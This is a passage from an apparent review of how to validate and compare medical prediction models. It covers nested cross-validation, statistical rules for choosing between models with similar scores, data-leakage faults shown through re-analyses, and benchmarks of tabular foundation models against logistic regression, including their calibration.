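3. Refit the chosen version on all of those remaining patients, and use it once to predict for the outer fold.
4. Repeat for every outer fold and calculate the final score from the outer predictions.

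If a team tries trees, a neural network and a scorecard and reports only the winner, that choice also belongs in step 2. The chosen settings can differ from one outer fold to the next, so the result measures the whole search-and-fit procedure. Developers then run the same search on all the patients to get the model they will use.

The main drawback of nested cross-validation is computing time. Baygin and colleagues count 1,010 model fits for ten outer folds, five inner folds and 20 candidate combinations of settings. Trying every combination of five settings with four values each takes 51,210 fits, while a random search of 100 combinations takes 5,010. They consider nesting unnecessary when the developers fixed every choice before seeing the data, or when they have a large test set that they use only once.

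Nested cross-validation removes the optimism that comes from choosing the best score, but the folds are still dependent because the outer training sets overlap. A developer comparing two models therefore still needs a rule for deciding whether the difference between their scores is real.

### One set of scores, four rules

Imagine that a team runs five-fold cross-validation on boosted trees and a scorecard, using the same folds for both, and gets these AUCs:

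| Fold | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.850 |
| Scorecard | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.840 |
| Difference | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.010 |

The trees lead by 0.010. The rules differ in how large a lead they require before the team should prefer the trees.

| Rule | Lead required | Result |
|---|---|---|
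| Highest mean score | more than 0 | Trees |
| One-standard-error rule | more than 0.013 | Scorecard |
| Paired t-test | more than 0.0088 | Trees |
| Paired t-test with the Nadeau–Bengio correction | more than 0.0132 | No significant difference |

**The one-standard-error rule.** Under this rule, developers choose the simplest model whose score is within one standard error of the best. Breiman and colleagues proposed it in 1984 for deciding how large a decision tree should be. The trees' fold scores have a standard deviation of 0.029, and dividing by √5 gives a standard error of 0.013. The cutoff is therefore 0.837, and the scorecard is the simplest model that meets it. This resembles choosing the simplest member of a Rashomon set, with the margin set by the noise in the test scores.

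The one-standard-error rule assumes that the estimated standard error is about right, although the folds are dependent. Chen and Yang (2021), in *The One Standard Error Rule for Model Selection*, checked this in simulations with penalized linear regression. The estimates ranged from less than half to more than twice the true value, and even with ten folds and simple data they could be 40% off in either direction. The rule was usually better at finding the features that mattered than choosing the model with the lowest cross-validation error, but its predictions were often worse.

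The rule can strongly favor simpler models. In one simulation in *Lasso tuning through the flexible-weighted bootstrap* (2019), it selected models half the size of those with the lowest error, about the size one would get by training on 23% of the data. This effect weakens as the data grow, because the standard error shrinks, so with enough patients the rule would select the trees even if the gap were still 0.01.

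Another weakness is that the rule uses the standard error of the trees' own score, 0.013, which ignores that both models were tested on the same patients. The trees' fold scores range from 0.81 to 0.88, but the differences between the models range only from 0 to 0.02. *Resonance Statistics-Informed Fitting Applied to Automated Cross Section Evaluation* (2026), a nuclear physics paper, uses a modified rule based on paired differences for this reason. In its test case, the original rule selected far too few components, while the modified one came close to the true number. In the example here, a limit of one standard error of the paired difference would favour the trees.

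For the paired t-test, the five differences have a mean of 0.010 and a standard deviation of 0.0071. Dividing the standard deviation by √5 gives a standard error of 0.0032, so t = 0.010/0.0032 = 3.16. With five folds, t has to exceed 2.78 for significance at the 5% level, so the trees' advantage is significant by this test. However, the test assumes that the five differences are independent, and they are not.

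The corrected t-test in Nadeau and Bengio's *Inference for the Generalization Error* replaces the factor 1/J in the variance with 1/J + n₂/n₁, where J is the number of test rounds and n₂ and n₁ are the sizes of the test and training sets. In five-fold cross-validation, 1/5 becomes 1/5 + 1/4 = 0.45. The standard error rises to 0.0047 and t falls to 2.11, below the critical value of 2.78.

Nadeau and Bengio derived the correction for repeated random splits, in which the same patient can appear in several test sets. It assumes, as an approximation, that the error on a test patient depends on that patient and the number of training patients, but not on who the training patients were. For k-fold cross-validation, where the test sets don't overlap, the correction is best treated as a rough allowance for shared training data. They tested it by drawing 500 small samples from a collection of 20,000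 images of letters. The uncorrected test gave false positives far more often than the intended 10% of the time, while the corrected test's rate was close to 10% or slightly below.

The correction also limits how much a team can raise t by repeating the procedure. If the team ran the five-fold comparison ten times with new partitions, and the spread of the differences stayed the same, the uncorrected t would rise from 3.16 to 10 with no new patients. The corrected t would rise only to 2.7. That is still above the significance threshold of about 2.0 for 50 rounds, so the correction reduces the effect of repetition but does not remove it.

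A t-test favors whichever model the team treats as the default, whether or not it is the simpler one. A t of 2.11 means keeping the scorecard if the team will switch only when the trees prove better, but it means keeping the trees if they are already in use and the scorecard is the proposed replacement. *Honesty in Causal Forests* (2025) expresses both the one-standard-error rule and a one-sided test at 5% as a number of standard errors by which the complex model must win, which is one for the rule and about 1.6 for the test. The choice between them is a convention, as is the 5% level.

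None of these rules reflects what a gap means for patients. In the example, the corrected 95% interval for the trees' advantage runs from −0.003 to 0.023, so the data are compatible with no advantage and also with one of 0.02. A team that finds "no significant difference" would therefore be wrong to conclude that the models are equally accurate. It would be better to decide beforehand how much accuracy loss is acceptable for a readable model, and then check whether the interval rules out a larger loss.

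### Tuning image classifiers with little data

Deep-learning developers usually tune their networks on a single validation set, because training each version several times is expensive. Buturović (2026), in *On Cross-Validation for Hyperparameter Optimization of Deep Learning Image Classifiers*, tested whether this is good enough for small medical data sets. One task was to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays, and another was to separate malignant or premalignant skin lesions from benign ones. For each, he drew development sets of 100, 300, 1,000 and 3,000 images and compared three ways of scoring 50 candidate settings:

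- Fixed holdout uses the same 80/20 split for every candidate.
- Reshuffled holdout draws a new 80/20 split for each candidate.
- Five-fold cross-validation averages each candidate's score over five folds.

He then retrained the winning version on the whole development set and measured its AUC on a large separate test set of 21,348 X-rays or 2,003 skin images. The estimation error is the absolute difference between the winning version's validation AUC and this test AUC. Each comparison averages 25 runs. The table shows how much cross-validation reduced the error for ResNet-18, a common image network.

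| Development images | X-rays, against fixed holdout | X-rays, against reshuffled | Skin, against fixed holdout | Skin, against reshuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.116 | 0.150 | 0.109 | 0.106 |
| 300 | 0.030 | 0.080 | 0.041 | 0.072 |
| 1,000 | 0.018 | 0.041 | 0.023 | 0.037 |
| 3,000 | 0.012 | 0.025 | 0.017 | 0.017 |

With 100 X-rays, the validation set has 20 images, of which about five show pneumonia. These form about 75 pairs of one sick and one healthy patient, so reordering a single pair changes the AUC by more than 0.01. Among 50 candidates, some will look much better than they are. Estimates were worse with reshuffling than with a fixed split in 11 of 12 medical comparisons, probably because reshuffling gives each candidate its own validation images, and a mediocre candidate can win with an easy set.

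The better estimates rarely led to better classifiers. On the skin images, the three methods never differed by more than 0.009 in final test AUC. On the X-rays, cross-validation beat fixed holdout by 0.051 with 100 images, by 0.012 with 300, and by no more than 0.005 with 1,000 or more. A second type of network gave similar results for estimation error. On a set of everyday photographs with 200 categories, the choice of method made almost no difference to either measure.

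Buturović concludes that cross-validation justifies roughly five times the computing when data are scarce, because it tells developers more reliably how good their model is. His study has no interpretable models, but its results are relevant to comparisons that include them. With 100 or 300 images, the choice of validation method alone shifted the error in a reported AUC by 0.03 to 0.15. A difference of 0.02 between a neural network and a readable alternative, each scored on its own small validation set, would be impossible to interpret. Even the cross-validation scores are those of the best of 50 candidates, chosen without nested cross-validation, and Buturović relied on the separate test set for the final measurement.

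### Networks with equal scores and different answers

Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, asked what a developer is choosing when they pick the network with the best score. They trained 1,500 networks on five kinds of medical images: abdominal CT scans, blood cells, breast ultrasounds, retinal scans and chest X-rays. The main experiment used 50 copies of each of four network types for each kind of image, 1,000 in all. The 50 copies in each set had the same training data and settings and differed only in the random starting weights of the last layer.

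Accuracy differed by as much as 16 percentage points between copies on breast ultrasound. But the researchers could statistically distinguish only two of the 1,000 networks from the best copy of the same type. The test sets were too small to do more, as these examples show:

| Task and network type | Test images | Error of the best copy | Error at which a copy is distinguishably worse |
|---|---|---|---|
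| Breast ultrasound, EfficientNetB2 | 156 | 7.1% | 17.9% |
| Retinal scans, ConvNeXt | 1,000 | 6.4% | 9.9% |
| Blood cells, ConvNeXt | 3,421 | 0.6% | 1.3% |
| Abdominal CT, ConvNeXt | 8,825 | 4.0% | 4.9% |

Lockfisch and colleagues use a strict criterion. They call two networks different only if their separate confidence intervals don't overlap, which doesn't take into account that both networks saw the same images. They also ran McNemar's test, which counts the images that one network gets right and the other gets wrong. For abdominal CT with ConvNeXt, this test separated the best copy from all but six of the other 49 on the test images. But picking the best of 50 on the same images used for the comparison exaggerates its lead. When they instead compared the others with the first copy, which they had used for tuning, 33 of the 49 were indistinguishable from it. The finding that nearly all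 copies perform the same is therefore partly a result of the strict criterion, but under either method some copies were always indistinguishable from the best one.

Within each group of copies, validation scores were a poor guide to test scores. Networks that did well on the validation images often did worse on the test images, and vice versa. The copy used for tuning did not stand out either, although the researchers had chosen the learning rate that suited it best.

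The networks with indistinguishable accuracy also gave different diagnoses for individual patients. Copies of ConvNeXt disagreed on only 1.2% of the blood cell test images, but copies of EfficientNetB2 disagreed on half of the breast ultrasound images, so those women's diagnoses could depend on the random seed chosen before training. The ultrasound figure counts an image if any of the 50 copies disagrees, so two copies picked at random would disagree much less often. It is also based on only 546 training images and 156 test images.

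More accurate networks were more consistent. Lockfisch and colleagues replaced a network of 5.3 million adjustable weights with one of 19.5 million. On retinal scans and breast ultrasound, accuracy rose by 4.4 points, and the share of images on which all 50 copies agreed rose by about 10 and 13 points. On the other three tasks, accuracy and agreement barely changed. This counts in favour of a flexible model when it is much more accurate, since patients then get fewer errors and less arbitrary answers.

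The researchers also combined up to ten copies of the model and accepted a diagnosis only when all of them agreed, leaving the other cases to a doctor. This generally improved accuracy and stability on the images where they agreed, but left more cases to the doctor. It could not catch errors that all the copies shared, which were common on chest X-rays.

### Choosing a model on its validation score

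Validation scores can identify models that are clearly worse, but they often can't rank the best ones. If a developer has 20 models with scores within 0.01 of one another and a few hundred test patients, which model scores highest is mostly chance. Choosing the most interpretable model then causes little demonstrable loss of accuracy, provided that the confidence interval for the difference excludes a loss large enough to matter to patients.

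The good models may not include a readable one. The networks that Lockfisch and colleagues compared were all black boxes, so their experiment doesn't show that a readable model would have scored as well on the same images. The Rashomon set theorem guarantees a readable one only when the good models have simple neighbours.

Equally good scorecards can disagree about a patient too, but a doctor can compare them row by row and find the item that causes the difference.

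## Re-analyses: what faulty validation does to the comparison

Choosing the more interpretable of two models with similar scores makes sense only if both scores are reliable. Leakage, in which information from the test data reaches the model during development, can inflate a score. Researchers can measure this effect by analysing the same records with and without the fault. Three especially common faults rarely raise every model's score by the same amount, so they can create, hide or reverse an accuracy gap.

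### Choosing features before the split

Suppose a team has 10,000 measurements from each of 60 patients and wants to keep the 20 most useful. The faulty procedure runs like this:

1. For each measurement, compare the sick and healthy patients among all 60, and keep the 20 measurements that separate them best.
2. Run ten-fold cross-validation with those 20 measurements.

The test patients' diagnoses help to choose the measurements in step 1, so step 2 only looks like proper cross-validation. The correct procedure repeats step 1 in every round, using only the nine training folds.

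Baygin and colleagues illustrate the fault with 60 patients who have random labels, half labelled sick, and 10,000 features of pure noise. Any model will be right about half the time on new patients. In a sample this small, a noise feature typically has a chance correlation of about 0.13 with the labels, but the strongest of 10,000 reaches about 0.5. The faulty procedure selects the strongest features using all 60 patients, so the chance pattern also holds in the test folds. In the example, accuracy is 93.3% (56 of 60) with features chosen before cross-validation and 51.7% (31 of 60) with features chosen inside it. Baygin and colleagues set these counts by hand, so the size of the drop is only illustrative.

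The drops are smaller on real data. Demircioğlu (2021), in *Measuring the bias of incorrect application of feature selection when using cross-validation*, fitted over 50,000 models to ten public sets of radiomics data, which are numerical features computed from tumour scans. Choosing features before cross-validation, instead of within it, raised the best AUC in all ten sets, by 0.02 to 0.15. The bias was larger with fewer patients per feature. With 100 prostate cases and 7,105 features, the faulty procedure gave an AUC of 1.00 and the correct one gave 0.85. With 260 cases and 264 features, the figures were 0.985 and 0.965.

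Filling in missing values using all the data is usually a milder fault. If a program replaces a missing blood result with the average over all patients, or with values from the most similar ones, the test patients' measurements influence the training data, but their diagnoses do not.

Early feature selection can inflate the results of flexible models more than those of the short formulas they are compared with. Developers often use flexible models on data with thousands of features, whereas doctors agreed on the formula's variables in advance, so it has no selection step that could leak test data. Becker, Neidert and colleagues (2026) measured this inflation in *Nested Cross-Validation Reveals Performance Inflation in MRI Radiomics for Early Mortality Prediction*, using data from 60 patients with glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. They predicted death within a year from 1,284 image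 features, from a few clinical variables such as age, or from both. The table gives the AUCs.

| Inputs | Features chosen on all 60 patients | Features chosen inside training folds |
|---|---|---|
| Image features | 0.816 | 0.593 |
| Clinical variables | 0.708 | 0.705 |
| Both | 0.812 | 0.698 |

After the correction, the image features went from 0.11 ahead to 0.11 behind. The drop may be larger than usual, because a settings error had reduced most patients' images to one or two shades of grey. This left many texture features close to noise, which makes a faulty selection step more likely to pick features that match the outcome by chance. For death within six months, the image features stayed ahead after the correction, at 0.815 against 0.705, though only 16 patients died that early. Measurements of the tumour's shape alone did better still, at 0.873, and the procedure most often chose the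 tumour's surface area, which any doctor can understand.

When both models start from the same features, faulty validation can inflate the simpler model's score more. In *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (2026), a benchmark on eight data sets, early feature selection raised the AUC of logistic regression by about 0.025 and that of a random forest by 0.007. This is probably because useless features tend to affect a forest less, so it depends less on the selection step.

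### Tuning and reporting on the same folds

Here developers report the best of many cross-validation scores as the model's accuracy, even though that score is partly luck. Nested cross-validation is designed to prevent this fault.

Baygin and colleagues give the example of 50 candidate models, each with a true accuracy of 86%, tested on the same 200 patients. If the models' errors are independent, the highest score among them will be 91.2% on average.

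Flexible models benefit more from faulty validation because they have more settings to try and because changing those settings tends to alter their predictions more. The larger changes spread out their scores, so the highest score is further above the average. Even nested cross-validation doesn't remove this advantage if developers change the models after seeing the outer scores.

### One patient on both sides of the split

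Many medical data sets contain several records per patient, such as repeated blood tests or hundreds of short recordings from a wearable sensor. A record-wise split assigns each record to the training or test set at random, while a subject-wise split keeps all of a patient's records in the same set.

Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017), in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, give a small example. Two healthy people walk at 1.0 and 0.4 metres per second, and two people with Parkinson's disease walk at 0.6 and 0.2. Each contributes ten recordings. With a record-wise split, a decision tree with three cut-offs can learn that 0.2 means sick, 0.4 healthy, 0.6 sick and 1.0 healthy, and it will get every test recording right only because it has learned to recognise the four people. With a subject-wise split, Saeb and colleagues put the accuracy at roughly 50%.

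A readable rule with a single cut-off, such as "sick if slower than 0.3", can classify at most three of the four people correctly, even with the record-wise split. The tree therefore appears 25 percentage points more accurate, but only because it memorises individuals. The more finely a model can divide the data, the more it can gain this way.

Saeb and colleagues then tested a random forest on smartphone recordings of 30 people doing six activities, such as walking and lying down. With record-wise cross-validation, the error was about 2% even with two people. With subject-wise cross-validation, it was 27% with two people and about 7% with all 30. In simulated data on patients and healthy people, the difference between the two methods shrank as the number of people grew, because individuals became harder to recognise, but it was still present with 32 people.

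They also reviewed 62 papers that predicted clinical outcomes from phones or wearable sensors, and found that 28 had used record-wise splits. Among the 47 papers with usable figures, the median error was 5.6% for record-wise studies and 13.0% for subject-wise ones. The papers covered different tasks, so the type of split may not explain the whole difference. A patient's records can properly appear in both the training and test sets if the model is meant to predict that patient's future and the training records come first.

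Repeated records from the same person also make a test set look larger than it is. Baygin and colleagues calculate that 600 brain-wave segments from 30 people, with a correlation of 0.6 within each person, carry about as much information as 48 independent segments. A gap of 0.02 that seems well supported by 600 test records may be impossible to detect with so few people.

Max Little, who reviewed the paper by Saeb and colleagues, argued in *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al* (2017) that subject-wise splitting corrects the score but leaves an important problem. A flexible model trained on many records from a few people may still learn mostly to tell those people apart.

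Duplicates cause similar trouble even when each patient should have only one record. In *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, exact copies on both sides of the split raised the AUC of a random forest by 0.026 and that of logistic regression by 0.007, probably because a forest can isolate a single patient and memorize the diagnosis. In *An empirical comparison of deep CNN architectures for heart sound classification* (2026), several neural networks reached 100% accuracy when the researchers left duplicate recordings in the data. Splitting by study doesn't always keep duplicates together. *bioLeak* (2026), which describes software for detecting leakage, reports more than 20,000 pairs of nearly identical samples in one collection of public studies, and some of these pairs span two studies.

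Developers sometimes create near-copies themselves. One heart disease study balanced its data by blending similar real patients into artificial ones, and did so before splitting the data into training and test sets. Blends of test patients could therefore end up in the training set. The method that appeared to perform best was k-nearest neighbours, which gives each patient the label of the most similar training patients. *Comment on Iacobescu et al. Evaluating Binary Classifiers for Cardiovascular Disease Prediction* (2026) repeated the analysis on about 307,000 survey respondents, splitting the data before balancing it. All the scores fell, and k-nearest neighbours lost its lead.

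### A re-analysis of 400 kidney records

Yang and Zhao (2026), in *Reproducibility and Leakage-Controlled Evaluation of Machine-Learning Models for Chronic Kidney Disease Classification*, checked for several of these faults in a public data set of 400 patient records with 24 fields each. Of these patients, 250 have chronic kidney disease. An earlier study had reported an accuracy of 98.3% for XGBoost on the original fields and 99.2% after what it called principal component analysis (PCA). On a test set of 120 patients, that improvement would amount to one more patient classified correctly. PCA replaces the fields with weighted sums of all of them, and a sum that may mix haemoglobin, appetite and blood pressure can't be read by a clinician as a measurement.

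Yang and Zhao locked away 120 records as a holdout and used the other 280 for development. They combined three choices:

- **Inputs:** all 24 named fields, the eight most informative named fields, or PCA components.
- **Missing values:** fill them with the median or most common value, fill numerical gaps from the five most similar patients, or delete incomplete records.
- **Algorithm:** one of nine, including logistic regression, a small decision tree, random forests and XGBoost.

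This gives 81 pipelines. Each went through five-fold cross-validation three times, and the researchers recalculated every filled-in value, feature choice and component from the training folds alone. They ranked the pipelines by these results and tested six finalists once on the holdout. An earlier version of the analysis had used all 400 records, so the holdout wasn't entirely unseen data. The table shows the best pipeline for each type of input among those that kept every patient. Extra Trees is a variant of the random forest.

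| Inputs | Algorithm | Cross-validated accuracy (± standard deviation across folds) | Correct in holdout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight named fields | Extra Trees | 0.9869 ± 0.0218 | 118 of 120 |
| All 24 named fields | Extra Trees | 0.9905 ± 0.0133 | 117 of 120 |
| 27 PCA components | Random forest | 0.9940 ± 0.0087 | 119 of 120 |

The unreadable PCA components beat the best pipeline that used named fields by 0.0036 before rounding, or about one patient in 280. This gap is less than half the standard deviation of either score. Yang and Zhao repeated the analysis with three other random splits. Across all four runs, PCA had the highest cross-validated accuracy three times but the highest holdout accuracy only once.

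The size of the advantage also depended on the algorithm. PCA improved XGBoost by 0.0155, more than four times as much, because XGBoost was not the best algorithm for the named fields. Compressed features would have looked much more valuable in a study that tried only XGBoost.

Yang and Zhao then used nested cross-validation to measure how much of the top score came from picking the best of 54 pipelines. The estimate fell from 0.9940 to 0.9845, and the advantage of PCA over the original fields shrank to 0.0024. The procedure chose nine different pipelines across the 15 outer folds and the original winner only twice.

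They also committed the first fault on purpose, by fitting all the preprocessing on the whole development set before cross-validation. The average accuracy of the 54 pipelines rose only from 0.9748 to 0.9752, although a different pipeline came first. The leak had little effect because there were only 24 fields and the selection step chose creatinine, haemoglobin and two other blood measurements in every training fold, so the test patients' diagnoses hardly affected the choice. In the random-label example, by contrast, the choice among 10,000 features depended entirely on chance.

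The near-perfect scores came largely from the data set. Doctors define chronic kidney disease partly by creatinine and urinary albumin, and several other fields record its consequences, such as anaemia. Without the kidney, urine and blood-count fields, the accuracy of Extra Trees fell from 0.99 to 0.89. With only seven fields, including age, blood pressure and diabetes, it was 0.84. The task was therefore closer to recognising an established diagnosis than to detecting disease early.

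Missing values also indicated who was sick. Sick patients were missing 3.6 fields on average, compared with 0.7 for healthy ones. A model trained only on which fields were blank reached an AUC of 0.85 to 0.88. This pattern is unlikely to hold in a hospital that orders tests differently. Deleting incomplete records made the task even easier. It removed 60% of the patients and left mostly healthy ones, and eight pipelines then had perfect scores.

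The study is a weaker test of whether readable *models* can compete, because Extra Trees is a black box even when its inputs have familiar names. Averaged over six combinations of inputs and methods of filling in missing values, logistic regression scored 0.968, a decision tree with at most six levels 0.969, and Extra Trees 0.991, a lead of about six patients in 280. But two of the six combinations used PCA components, and Yang and Zhao fixed all settings in advance without searching for a better small tree or scorecard.

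Information recorded after a diagnosis can raise all models' scores about equally. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) compared ten models, some interpretable and some flexible. Their AUCs were between 0.891 and 0.893 with all the survey features, and between 0.840 and 0.844 without two features that reflect an existing diagnosis. The type of model mattered far less than those two features. Splitting the data more carefully can't fix this, because the test patients have the same features.

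### What to check in a reported accuracy gap

Faulty validation has affected the wider debate over machine learning and regression. In a review of 282 comparisons between the two, the studies at high risk of bias favoured machine learning.

The number of separate patients in the test data matters more than the number of records. A paper should state that each patient's records stayed on one side of the split, and which steps came before the split. "We used ten-fold cross-validation" isn't enough, because the researchers may have chosen the features beforehand. *Radiomics and deep learning for immune checkpoint inhibitor outcomes* (2026), a review of cancer imaging, says that scaling, corrections for different scanners and the choice of decision threshold should also use only the training data. It points to TRIPOD+AI and PROBAST+AI, two published guides for reporting and judging prediction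 models.

For a fair comparison, the readable model needs the same patients, access to the same information and a similar amount of tuning. If the paper compares the best of 50 neural networks with one logistic regression on default settings, part of the gap comes from the extra effort spent on the neural networks. It also matters when each feature became available. If every model scores close to 100%, some of the inputs may be part of the diagnosis.

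Readers who have the data and code can shuffle the diagnoses at random and rerun the whole procedure, including feature selection. Accuracy should fall to chance, and a clearly higher score points to leakage. If patients have several records, all records from one patient should get the same new label. Otherwise the test will miss a model that scores well by recognising patients. The test also can't detect features recorded after the diagnosis, because shuffling breaks their link with the label too. Someone who knows how the hospital collects its data has to check those.

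## Head-to-head comparisons on patient records

Researchers usually measure the accuracy gap by fitting several models to the same table of patient records and comparing their scores. Each comparison is limited by the weaknesses of its data and validation, so reviewers have tried to pool many of them.

### A review of 282 comparisons

The best-known review is by Christodoulou, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning*. They collected 71 studies from 2016 and 2017 that had compared logistic regression with machine learning for a yes/no outcome. The median study had 1,250 patients and 19 candidate features, and the usual rivals to regression were classification trees, random forests, small neural networks and support vector machines. The reviewers checked each comparison for five sources of bias:

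1. The validation was faulty, or the paper left it unclear.
2. Only one of the two models went through a data-driven choice of features beforehand.
3. The two models received continuous features in different forms, such as age in years for one and age bands for the other.
4. The two models had different candidate features.
5. The researchers corrected for a rare outcome in only one of the models.

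A comparison counted as low-risk only if it was clearly free of all five. The reviewers compared the models on the logit of the AUC, ln(AUC/(1 − AUC)), because the AUC can't go above 1 and a gain of 0.02 means more near the top of the scale. The last column below shows what their results would mean for a task on which logistic regression has an AUC of 0.75.

| Comparisons | Number | Advantage of machine learning in logit(AUC), with 95% interval | AUC of machine learning if regression has 0.75 |
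|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk of bias | 145 | 0.00 (−0.18 to 0.18) | 0.75 (0.71 to 0.78) |
| High risk of bias | 137 | 0.34 (0.20 to 0.47) | 0.81 (0.79 to 0.83) |

Machine learning was clearly ahead only in comparisons with a possible fault, most often in the validation. In 48 of the 71 studies, the validation was biased or unclear for at least one model, often because the researchers had tuned settings or chosen features on all the data. The comparisons with and without possible faults came from different diseases and data sets, so bias may not explain the whole difference between them, but the re-analyses of single data sets show a similar pattern.

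The low-risk result is weaker evidence of equality than the title suggests. Its confidence interval allows a gap of about 0.03 in either direction, which is larger than most of the gaps in dispute. The result also averages over all kinds of machine learning, including single classification trees, which did worse than the other methods throughout. The best flexible model on a given task may therefore have been somewhat ahead.

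But many of the regressions were crude. Only seven of the 71 studies examined whether a feature had a curved effect, and 63 did not explicitly mention interactions, in which the effect of one feature depends on another. A regression that allowed curved effects, or a generalized additive model, might have done better.

Christodoulou and colleagues excluded predictions from individual images or signals and data with very large numbers of features, so their result doesn't apply to scans or genetic data. It also covers only how well the models rank patients. Of the 71 studies, 56 (79%) did not address calibration, and only one measured whether using the model would improve decisions.

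### Networks pretrained on synthetic tables

The review predates tabular foundation models, which are neural networks trained in advance on large numbers of tables, often artificial ones. The best known, TabPFN, was trained on millions of synthetic tables. A hospital gives it the records and outcomes of past patients together with a new patient's record, and it returns the new patient's risk in one pass, without the usual model fitting. TabPFN is a black box because it gives doctors no coefficients or splits to inspect.

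TabPFN's developers, Hollmann and colleagues, reported in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (2025) that it beat all earlier methods on tables of up to 10,000 rows. In 2.8 seconds it outperformed a combination of the strongest rivals tuned for four hours. Those were general benchmarks, and results in medicine have been mixed. Shaktah, Gustav and colleagues count 21 earlier clinical comparisons in *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions* (2026). Seven favoured TabPFN, seven favoured established methods, and in seven the result depended on the task.

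Shaktah and colleagues then ran their own benchmark of 12 yes/no tasks, such as metastasis, hereditary hearing loss and survival after colorectal cancer. The data sets had between 788 and 139,528 patients and between 15 and 1,877 features. TabPFN beat the best of twelve established methods on two tasks and lost on the other ten, though most differences in AUC were within 0.02. TabPFN also took about 5.5 times as long to run.

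The comparison was harder for TabPFN than this count suggests, because on each task it was compared with whichever of the twelve methods had the highest AUC on that task, and part of that method's lead is luck. The researchers also used a single test set per task and resampled only the training patients. Their confidence intervals therefore leave out the chance variation in which patients ended up in the test set, and would make small differences look more certain than they are.

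The best established method was always an ensemble of trees: LightGBM on six tasks, another form of boosting on five, and a random forest on one. Logistic regression and a single decision tree were also tested but never came first. These rankings don't show how much accuracy a hospital would lose by choosing logistic regression, because a method can come first by 0.001 or by 0.1.

*Systematic evaluation of machine learning models for clinical risk prediction* (Wu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) compares ten models on eight data sets from a hospital in Jining, China, using five-fold cross-validation repeated ten times. TabPFN and the boosted-tree program CatBoost ranked highest overall. On a data set of 289 patients, TabPFN had an AUC of 0.887, CatBoost 0.883 and logistic regression 0.831. On another, CatBoost had 0.786 and logistic regression 0.785. On a third, TabPFN had 0.901, while CatBoost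 and logistic regression both had 0.887. On these three data sets from one hospital, logistic regression's AUC was therefore 0.001 to 0.056 lower than the highest given here.

The reported interval for TabPFN on the 289 patients extends only 0.011 to either side. By the usual approximation it should extend nearly 0.04, since repeating the cross-validation adds no patients. A high AUC did not guarantee a useful model. On one data set, TabPFN had by far the highest AUC, 0.846, but at the chosen threshold it detected fewer than 8% of the patients who had the outcome, and no model detected more than 10%.

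Several other networks designed for tables did badly. TabNet had an AUC of 0.35 on the 289 patients, worse than guessing. It also consistently lagged in *An empirical study of machine learning robustness and scalability*, a benchmark on emergency and critical-care data. XGBoost remained one of the strongest methods in that benchmark, and the tabular foundation models came close to it.

Differences in the size and shape of the datasets explain some of these contradictions. In *Retrieval-aligned Tabular Foundation Models Enable Robust Clinical Risk Prediction* (2026), TabPFN and related pretrained models ranked high on 12 small and medium-sized sets of hospital records, but boosted trees outperformed them on two large collections of intensive-care records. In experiments that varied the data, the pretrained models' relative performance fell as the number of features grew and the outcome became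 rarer.

Part of the reason is that these networks can't always process a large cohort at once, so some versions retrieve the past patients most similar to the new one and process only those. When records have hundreds of columns, most of them irrelevant to the outcome, two patients may look alike in ways unrelated to their risk. If only 1% of patients have the outcome, the similar patients may all lack it. The researchers trained a better method of choosing similar patients, and it ranked first on both the smaller and the larger data sets. They designed both the method and the benchmark, so another team should repeat the comparison.

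### Checking predicted risks against known ones

A doctor never observes a patient's true risk, only whether the patient became ill, so calibration on real data is always an estimate. In a simulation, the researcher writes the formula that produces each patient's risk and can compare a model's prediction with the true risk. Ebrahim (2026), in *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction*, made this comparison for three current networks, TabPFN-3.5, TabICLv2 and Mitra-v2. Ebrahim registered the analysis in October 2026, before the main run, including the margins for judging whether two models were equivalent.

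The reference model was a penalized logistic regression. The penalty keeps the coefficients stable when few patients have the outcome, and a correction makes the average predicted risk equal the observed rate. The 48 core scenarios, all with eight features, combined four kinds of formula for the true risk (straight-line effects, curved effects, interactions, and an asymmetric link between features and risk) with outcome rates of 3%, 10% and 30% and with 200, 500, 1,000 and 3,000 development patients. Ten more scenarios changed the features or the amount of curvature, and another 1,000 designs used randomly drawn settings.

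The main measure was the average distance between the predicted risk and the true risk of patients with that prediction. Two models counted as equivalent if their distances were within one percentage point of each other, or within 0.3 points when the outcome rate was 3%. TabPFN-3.5 was equivalent to the regression in 44 of the 48 core scenarios and better in four. Mitra-v2 was equivalent in 44 and better in two, and the comparison was inconclusive in the other two. TabICLv2 was equivalent in 40, better in four and worse in four. The networks were better only with 200 patients and an outcome rate of 3%, or about six patients with the outcome.

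In small samples, the regression's predicted risks were too extreme. With 200 patients and an outcome rate of 10%, its calibration slope was typically about 0.75, where 1 is ideal. At that slope, a patient with a predicted risk of 40% has an actual risk of about 30%. The networks' slopes were usually closer to 1.

Every method failed often, which is the more worrying result for hospitals. Ebrahim called a model weakly calibrated if its average risk, intercept and slope were all close to the truth. The table shows how often models developed on 3,000 patients met this standard.

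| Model | Outcome rate 3% | Outcome rate 10% | Outcome rate 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalized regression, TabPFN-3.5, Mitra-v2 | 35–50% of samples | 63–78% | 75–83% |
| TabICLv2 | 1–3% | 8–13% | 29–39% |

Much of TabICLv2's miscalibration came from a default setting that makes all its predictions more extreme. At an outcome rate of 10%, changing that setting to its neutral value raised the share of samples in which the model achieved weak calibration from 8–13% to 62–71%.

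The generalized additive model, which is also interpretable, had the worst calibration of all the models with 200 patients. Its predicted risks were off by 4 to 5 percentage points on average, compared with 2 to 4 for the regression. Fitting a curve for each feature takes more data than fitting a straight line, so this model is a poor choice for a very small study, even though it fits curved effects better than other interpretable models.

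Two features of the design limit what the ties mean. The margins were wide, and in 12 of the 48 scenarios even a model that predicted the true risk counted only as equivalent to the regression. The measure also can't detect whether a model tells patients apart, so a useless model that gave every patient the average risk would count as perfectly calibrated. Where the true formula contained interactions, the regression may have ranked patients less well than the networks and still tied.

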